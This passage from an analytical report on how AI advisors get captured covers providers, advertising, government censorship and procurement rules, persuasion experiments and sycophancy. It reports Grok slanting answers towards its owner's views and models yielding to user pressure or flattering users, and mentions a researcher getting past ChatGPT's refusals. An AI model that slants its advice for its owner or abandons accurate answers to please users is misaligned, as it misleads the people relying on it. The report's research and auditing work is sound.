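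One way to recognise capture is to ask whether the AI's advice would change if its owner's interests changed and the evidence stayed the same. Advice can be captured in this way even if nobody ordered the slant.

### Where a provider can intervene

A provider first chooses the training data. It could leave out reporting that criticises its products, or add thousands of documents that support its views. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies seldom publish their training data. But choosing the data gives a provider only imprecise control over the AI's advice. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs.

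In feedback training, the provider could give higher scores to answers that take a gentler tone on subjects that affect its business. Outsiders don't see the scores, but they can compare a new model's answers with the previous version's, or test the model with web search turned off. Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor who leads the research studio Convovo, ran the second kind of test on 30 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that without search, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok 4.7 declined in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. GPT's preference therefore probably comes from its training, though the test can't show whether the training data or the feedback caused it.

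The system prompt is much quicker to change. Users can ask a chatbot to reveal its prompt, but the answer may be made up. In Parikh's study, every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is enough for detailed political instructions, although the hidden text may be purely technical.

The choice of sources can affect an AI's advice more than anything in the model does. Parikh asked Grok and GPT, with search turned on, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. GPT often used Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content partnerships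 with the last three. OpenAI objected that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines such requests. It did so in Parikh's first test, but he later got around the refusals with simple prompts.

Outsiders can count the sources an answer cites, but they can't see which pages the software passed over or what a partnership contract says. A slanted list of sources also doesn't prove that anyone intended the slant. Miyazaki and Hall collected 36,300 answers from five models asked which party fictional Japanese voters should support. Some models drew on the website of the Japan Communist Party's newspaper and classified it as news media. Stanford APARC adds that letting a model search X made its recommendations in Japan more left-leaning, the opposite of what people familiar with American X would expect.

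A provider also decides what its chatbot refuses to do. Outsiders can observe refusals by asking the same question many times, but refusals can change without announcement. Princeton CITP's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an audit in which volunteers in five states asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. When they said what they cared about most and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the midterms. A week after the election, it gave the name of a candidate they should have voted for in 34 of 616 answers.

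ChatGPT's sources had changed too. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to these questions cited Democracy Works, a non-profit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but afterwards none did. Princeton CITP can't say whether the change in sources or the past tense of the question caused the recommendations. Most of the recommendations favoured Democrats, but nothing in the audit suggests that OpenAI stood to gain from them.

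Finally, a provider can sell influence over what users see. Anyone can see a labelled advertisement, but if a company paid to have its product recommended in the answer itself, users would see only a recommendation. An outsider could at best notice that the chatbot had begun to name the product more often.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

Grok has failed publicly more often than its rivals, so it provides the clearest examples of these mechanisms. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it posted replies to X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk, who was born there, had promoted. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast's account received one of these replies after asking for a player's statistics.

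xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It had given a similar explanation in February 2025, after users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company blamed an unauthorised modification both times.

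The company then published Grok's system prompts, set up round-the-clock monitoring and promised that no employee could change a prompt without review. It didn't name the person responsible or, as Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out, explain how one person could have had such access unnoticed. If xAI's account is right, an insider broke the company's rules, and users got one person's politics from a source that many of them consult to settle arguments. They noticed because the replies were absurdly off topic. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

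Two months later, xAI released Grok 4, and users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this at the first attempt. In *Grok* (2025), he describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and watching it search X for Musk's posts on the subject. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in another user's test, 54 of the 64 citations for a question on the same conflict concerned Musk. Grok didn't consult Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, but it did on abortion and immigration.

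The system prompt did not instruct Grok to search for Musk's views. For controversial questions, it instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok had inferred that Musk's view was relevant because he owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that xAI soon said it had stopped the searches.

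If these explanations are right, a model can end up following its owner's views without anyone telling it to, and reading the published prompt would not have revealed this. Users found out because Grok displayed its searches, but there would have been no searches to see if the same tendency had come from training.

The evidence from 2026 is less clear. In The Washington Post's test, 40% of Grok's answers gave only left-leaning arguments and 33% gave only right-leaning ones, so Grok was not simply repeating Musk's views. On transgender rights, it took only a right-leaning position, which matched Musk's. The Decoder concludes that someone probably intervened on that topic. This is possible, but a model that gives mixed answers will agree with its owner on some of them by chance. In Parikh's study, Grok was also more willing to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal,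 so it wasn't simply favoring one party.

### Whether models favour their makers

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok that Musk promoted as an alternative to Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared the two. The many Grokipedia articles that carried Wikipedia's free licence were on average 90% similar to the originals. Overall, Grokipedia cited twice as many sources per article, but a larger share of them were unreliable. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, while English Wikipedia never cited it.

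Researchers can use Grokipedia to test whether a model judges its maker's product leniently. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 politicians in both encyclopedias, on a scale from strongly biased against the politician (−2) to strongly biased in favour (+2). The table gives the average distance from neutral.

| Model used as judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | How much more bias it found in Grokipedia |
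|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.71 | 34% |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.19 | 48% |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Grok | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |

Even Grok rated Grokipedia as the more biased of the two, but it found a much smaller difference than the other judges did, as one would expect if it were a little lenient towards its own writing. Kim and colleagues found that models overrate other models from their own company, which makes some leniency plausible. Vlahos and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Grok may be an undiscriminating judge in general.

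The ratings also suggest that Grokipedia was kinder to politicians from economically right-wing parties and harsher on those from socially liberal ones, whereas Wikipedia mildly favoured social liberals. A politician's ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues haven't checked the models' ratings against human ones, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

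Neither result shows how a chatbot answers questions about its maker's lawsuits, accidents or competitors, the topics on which a company has most to gain from slanted answers. An auditor could ask each model the same questions about several AI companies and check whether its answers favor its own maker. This would not require access to the model's parameters or training data.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

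Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI (Storyboard18, 2026). In January 2026, he confirmed that ChatGPT would carry ads, citing the cost of running AI and the wish to serve people who don't pay. By 31 August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October, OpenAI put the totals at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*).

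OpenAI calls its main safeguard "answer independence" and promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also promises to label ads and keep them separate from answers. In October, the company described how it chooses ads. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then uses both to find matching ads. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), all this runs separately from the system that writes the reply, so a delay in one doesn't hold up the other. An auction helps decide which ads appear, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

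Information therefore passes from the conversation to the ads, and OpenAI promises that none passes back. This design makes it unlikely that an advertiser could buy a sentence in an answer, but OpenAI still has a financial interest in conversations that lead to purchases. Suppose engineers are choosing between two versions of a model, and users of one click more ads because its answers encourage buying slightly more. If the company picks that version, its answers will be biased towards advertisers as a group, even though they contain no ads. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but a separate ad system would not prevent it.

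The boundary between advice and advertising may also move. OpenAI has begun testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI as looking for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. A user chatting with a company's agent inside ChatGPT may find it harder to tell advice from advertising.

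In March 2026, an update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that ads had no effect on consumer trust. That doesn't show whether ads influence the answers, because users would keep trusting answers whose slant they couldn't see. A better test would put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT before and after a company starts advertising, and on accounts with and without ads. Testers would have to make sure both accounts used the same model.

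### How much slanted advice moves people

Capture matters partly because slanted advice seems to sway people. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to suggest phrases supporting one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also moved towards it.

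*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which AI systems openly tried to persuade people. It included four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

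| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same group of debaters after coaching (43 of 56) | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching tool also showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

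The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to participants' sense that the persuader was making things up.

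In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. But people may consult a chatbot every day, and nobody has yet measured whether many small pushes in the same direction add up.

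These figures are a poor guide to the effect of a captured advisor. Hackenburg's models argued for one side as hard as they could, with paid participants who had agreed to a conversation. A captured advisor would more likely leave out an option or describe it a little coldly, as in the writing experiment. Each answer would probably influence people less, but the advisor would reach far more people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI may gain power even if everyone has equal access to it, because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for.

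### Competition, reputation and published rules

Users will leave a slanted AI advisor for a better one, as defenders of commercial AI can argue, only if they notice the slant and dislike it. Musk advertises Grok's politics as a reason to choose it. Users do have a real choice, since in The Washington Post's test Google's Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers and GPT-5.5 in only 17%. Rival models can also expose one another's slants, as Shulman hopes. But competition doesn't help against a slant that all providers have reason to share, for example in favour of light regulation of AI.

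The risk to a company's reputation works best as a check on obvious mistakes. xAI stopped Grok's "white genocide" replies within hours and its searches for Musk's views within days, after users had posted screenshots of both. Princeton CITP needed a browser extension and more than 300 volunteer sessions to establish that ChatGPT had become more willing to recommend candidates. Most changes of that kind will never become a scandal, because no single user sees enough answers to spot them.

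Some companies have also published rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant never to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own" and, by default, to take an objective point of view. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to foster "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". It also tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people, except that Claude should consider the harm its own conduct might do to the company.

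The companies themselves enforce these rules, mainly by training their models to follow them and testing the results. The documents instruct the model, but they don't bind the company, which can rewrite them or train the next model differently. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would first need evidence that the company had broken it. (Governments may also impose rules of their own on content, and these can themselves be a route to capture.)

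A company's own tests may not be enough to show whether its AI is politically biased. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show detectable political bias, but The Washington Post found that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. These figures could both be accurate. Most questions people ask ChatGPT aren't about politics, so biased answers would be a tiny share of the total even if they were common on political questions. The newspaper asked only about contested issues and required very short answers, which leave little room for a second side. To check whether the model follows the rule, someone other than OpenAI would need to measure the share of its political answers that are biased.

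Published rules still help auditors decide what to look for. Anyone can test a promise of even-handedness by changing the party or company named in a question and comparing the answers. Auditors need to repeat these tests regularly. The tests are most informative on real accounts like those in the Princeton study, because a model may answer differently there than it does for developers.

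## How governments can control AI advisors

A government can influence what chatbots tell its citizens without running one. It can pass a law on which answers are allowed, or refuse to buy systems whose answers it dislikes. It can also pay for a national model and appoint the people in charge of it, or privately threaten to cancel a company's contracts. In most of these cases the provider makes the changes, using the same training data, feedback and system prompts it could use for its own ends. China has gone furthest with law, while the United States has mainly used its power as a customer.

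### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how they work. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans, among other things, content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. These terms are broad, so a company has to guess which answers an official would object to, and it is often safest to refuse to answer.

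Under Article 17, any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. The company must also use lawful training data, and screen and retrain the model to prevent illegal content. The regulator then audits models itself, focusing heavily on how often they respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

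The regulator also intervenes after launch. It reported that during a campaign from April to July 2025, the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 began blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. According to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025.

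### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents or Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

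Some of the answers were false, which is harder for a user to notice than a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models and about 8% for two other Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. It's hard to tell from a single answer like this whether the model was censoring or making things up.

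The law may not be the only cause. After decades of censorship, Chinese text on the web contains little about some protests, so a model could lack information about them even if nobody instructed it to withhold any. If missing text were a cause, models should do worse in Chinese than in English. They did, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That second gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese models weren't just worse at answering questions.

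ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that came out before the Measures took effect, refused least often. Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain this, and that their study doesn't prove that the Measures caused the refusals. Still, the Measures are the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

### Downloaded copies and other languages

Some Chinese companies release open models, which people can run themselves to avoid any censorship filter on the company's website. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that running a copy of DeepSeek's R1 doesn't remove the censorship, because it is in the model itself.

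The study's dataset contains about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that none of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step on these prompts. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the rest. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come.

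Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that triggered censorship, so the 10,030 prompts don't show how often R1 censors. The comparison with American models was necessary to distinguish censorship from ordinary refusals. In an older collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83%, and many of those prompts were harmful requests that any cautious model would refuse.

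Even retraining doesn't always remove the slant. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, tested Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market and found that some still gave answers in line with Chinese political orthodoxy. Customers of these companies might not know that the models came from China.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares how often language models refuse questions about political figures in different languages. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. Both refused most often in Arabic, but Chinese rules are probably not the reason for that, because the French company Mistral's model did the same. Some of the refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person.

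China's control of its media can also affect foreign models, even if Chinese officials have no power over the companies that develop them. According to a paper in *Nature* described by Fortune (2026), CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use for training, contains more than three million Chinese-language documents linked to state-coordinated media. Versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. The models were therefore probably trained on the material, though a model that can reproduce a slogan won't necessarily express support for it.

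### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that restricts which language models US federal agencies may buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be neutral, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

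The order's stated aim is reliable AI for the government, and there is a good case for it. Someone who asks a benefits office's chatbot a question shouldn't get political opinions along with the answer. The order cites an AI that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in pictures, and The Washington Post's test of chatbots on political questions also suggests that slant is a problem. The order leaves private customers free to buy whatever AI they like, and recommends that the government be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results, which could help outsiders detect a slant of any kind.

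Critics mainly object that officials decide what counts as ideology. The order names only one example, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Suppose an official asks a model whether employers discriminate by race, and it cites experiments in which researchers sent out identical CVs under different names. One agency could see this answer as scientific inquiry and another as DEI. A vendor that can't predict how an agency will see it may train its model to avoid the subject, much as Chinese companies train their models to avoid certain subjects. The order's defenders can reply that it also requires accuracy, so a vendor could defend a well-supported answer. But the vendor would have to be willing to argue with its customer.

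In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Under the memo by Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, every vendor of a language model must supply:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

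For some uses, an agency may ask for more, including the system prompt, the kinds of answers that filters block, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding the model's parameters where they can. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

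Hickok (2026), by contrast, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. On this view, the rules may be too weak to catch a biased model even if everyone agreed on what counts as bias.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then wrote its own contract clause. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) dates the first draft to March 2026, a revision to June and the final version to 28 September. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much stricter about ideology than the final clause, described in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

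| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No favouring "ideological dogmas" such as DEI, and no intentional partisan judgments | Both bans dropped; vendors must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government tests | May cover bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" | The same |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
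| Cost of removing the system after a termination for cause | Vendor pays all reasonable costs | Vendor pays at most 25% of the affected order |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Vendors must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |

Under the March draft, GSA could also keep its tests secret from vendors. Secrecy makes it harder for vendors to train a model just to pass the tests, but it would have kept the public from seeing what the government considered ideological.

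Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of the revised draft (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version pleased more people. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls it less open to political abuse than the drafts, though he thinks an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepts that the government should test models for bias, but worries that nobody has defined "ideological content" and that officials could use the label to reject vendors over material they dislike.

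The executive order itself still binds agencies, and vendors must still document on request how they test for the unbiased AI principles. GSA also plans a formal rule with another round of public comments. The requirements cover only what the government buys, so a company could sell agencies a special version and leave its public chatbot unchanged. But maintaining two versions costs money, and some companies may find it easier to change the model for everyone. No one seems to have measured yet whether the order has changed any model's answers.

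### State-built models and pressure on companies

A government that builds its own model can shape it without having to persuade a vendor. Under Vought's memo, American agencies that do this should document how they trained and evaluated the model, what controls they built in and how they use feedback. Vendors must provide similar information, but an agency that builds its own model would both choose the model's slant and report on its neutrality.

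Switzerland's Apertus shows how a public project can limit this problem. Researchers at two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and at the national supercomputing centre built the model and chose its training data. In September 2025 they released it with its parameters, training data and methods. The state pays for much of this work, but ministers don't write the model's answers. Anyone can check it for a slant or keep a copy that a later government cannot alter. These protections don't extend to a chatbot that somebody else builds on Apertus, because its operator can add its own system prompt.

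Governments can also pressure a company without making any rule about content. In early 2026, federal agencies received an order to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Defense Department. Hayes, Shirley and Timm write that the dispute reportedly began with an ultimatum about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model. The dispute was over permitted uses, not the model's answers to the public, so it isn't an example of censorship. But it showed other companies that they could lose federal business, and an official could privately make the same threat to get an answer changed. GSA's March draft would have written part of this pressure into contracts by barring a vendor's AI from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies.

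### Whether fewer advisors are easier to control

The usual argument against a single AI oracle is that a government would have to capture only one provider. Suppose an official secretly asks each provider to play down a scandal, and each has a 20% chance of refusing and telling the press. If everybody uses the same provider, the request succeeds 80% of the time. If ten providers decide independently, all ten comply quietly only 11% of the time (0.8^10), and one that tells the press may be enough to expose the others.

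China has hundreds of AI providers, yet its regulator controls them all through one set of rules. Each company pays for its own screening and retraining, so each additional provider costs the state little more than a registration and an occasional audit. The providers' decisions also aren't independent, because they all face the same penalties.

Having many providers may still help a little. If the refusals of Baichuan, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot in Pan and Xu's study were independent, all three would refuse the same question only about 7% of the time. But the refusals probably overlap a good deal, because the companies are trying to satisfy the same regulator. Foreign chatbots would be more useful to a Chinese user, but China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

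Secret pressure is much easier when there are few AI providers, but their number matters far less when a government can openly pass a law that binds them all. People then need courts that can strike the law down, or access to providers and downloaded models beyond the government's reach. A single oracle that rival parties all audit, as Shulman proposes, might resist secret pressure better than ten chatbots that nobody checks, but it would be an easier target for a government that had first removed the auditors.

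*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a further danger that doesn't depend on the number of AI providers. States have always needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which gives those people some influence. If AI does most of the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. AI also gives that state more influence over their culture and behaviour. Censorship is already a small example, because a retrained model can replace many human censors, any of whom might have refused an order. The larger argument is about a future economy, and today's states still depend heavily on their people.

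### How a regime can mislead itself

A government that controls its country's AI advisors may end up believing what they say. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines a ruling party that scores people on a loyalty index and uses AI to maximize their scores. Those who truly believe the party line score best, so the AI makes people believe it. Some of these people later become the party's leaders and make decisions based on what the AI taught them.

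Officials may also compete to look loyal through their choice of AI advisors. Shulman gives the example of Iran's ruling clerics, who might notice that some AIs weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it. They could decide to favour the second kind and use it themselves, since a cleric who kept a more sceptical advisor would look disloyal. Each time this happened, the leadership could become more extreme and less able to recognise its mistakes. The Soviet state's support for Trofim Lysenko's false biology is an earlier example of this danger.

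A cynical regime could try to avoid this by keeping an honest AI for its leaders and giving the public a censored one. Shulman's story about COVID-19 requires a similar arrangement, because in it China's leadership acts on frank warnings from its AI. But the leaders would have to know they needed the honest version, and their subordinates would have to dare to pass on its answers. Both are harder for people who grew up with the censored version.

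Wiblin, the interviewer, thought a state that imposed such advisors on everyone would be more dangerous than scattered groups that each chose an extreme one, because the groups would at least keep disagreeing with one another. Shulman's best guess was that AI would greatly improve people's understanding of the world overall, but he had few remedies for regimes already committed to their delusions. Researchers could warn leaders about the danger, and companies in freer countries could refuse to supply models for propaganda, although a dictatorship could still download an open model and retrain it.

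## Personalized and flattering advisors, and the loss of common ground

A censored chatbot gives everyone the same slanted answer, but a chatbot can also tell each user what they hoped to hear. No government or owner has to order this, because users reward such answers. If enough people relied on such advisors, the result could be fragmentation, in which different groups lose shared facts because their advisors tell them different things.

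### Circumstances, opinions and flattery

An AI can personalize its answers by adapting them to a user's circumstances or to the user's opinions, and these are very different practices. Suppose a mother who mixes baby formula with tap water and a man who drinks from his own well both ask whether the town's fluoride plan should worry them. Good advice for the two would differ because their circumstances differ. Now suppose two neighbours with the same water and the same health ask how strong the evidence of harm is. The chatbot tells the one who opposes fluoridation that the evidence is strong and the one who supports it that the evidence is weak. Because the chatbot fitted its answers to their opinions, at least one of them now believes something false.

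Flattery is also different, since a chatbot may praise the opponent's careful research and still report the evidence correctly. Like agreement, flattery becomes sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy.

Testers can tell these practices apart by changing one detail of a question at a time. The advice may have to change if the user's water supply changes, but the answer to a factual question should stay the same if only the user's opinion changes. Advice about what to do is less clear-cut, because a vegetarian's opinions about meat are a good reason to suggest different recipes. The personalized AI helped simulated research teams, but it adapted only to their circumstances, so its success isn't evidence for adapting to opinions.

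Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, point out that a model with access to a user's personality, preferences and earlier conversations can better tailor its agreement to that user. They tested nine leading models and found that personalization made them more emotionally agreeable, but its effect on their independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing.

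### How training on approval produces sycophancy

An answer's score in feedback training usually combines several measures. Suppose the score is (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval, where approval is how much users like the answer. A candid answer gets 1.0 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.8 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher if w is below 0.4, but above that, training favours the flattering answer, although nobody at the company asked for flattery.

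Something like this happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

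Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so it released the update. The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

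OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Still, the episode shows that a company can measure a rise in users' approval and release a worse advisor. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a launch.

Later models still tend to agree with the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model. On three sets of two-option questions, it agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. They also gave the model four sets of instructions and had a simulated user keep pressing for a wrong answer.

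| Instructions in the system prompt | Accuracy on general knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53% | 82% |
| None (the default) | 54% | 60% |
| Be supportive, disagree gently | 54% | 45% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 54% | 9% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so only differences within a column are meaningful. The instructions barely affected what the model could answer but had a very large effect on whether it kept its answer. A willing provider can therefore remove a good deal of sycophancy without retraining.

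How a user objects also matters. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models most often gave in to a wrong user when the objection came with citations. A resident who pastes in a campaign leaflet with footnotes may therefore get more false agreement than one who only says she disagrees.

### Experiments on personal disputes

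The best-known experiments concern quarrels between people, not politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisors and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the writer behaved badly in every post they chose, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. A model could disagree with the forum only by siding with the writer, so some of the 51% may be ordinary disagreement rather than flattery.

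Naveed and Fain used a test that partly avoids this. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories, with each pair describing the same conflict from opposite sides. By default, the model cleared both parties of blame in 25% of pairs. When told to put accuracy first, it still did so in 19%, perhaps because in some conflicts neither side has done much wrong.

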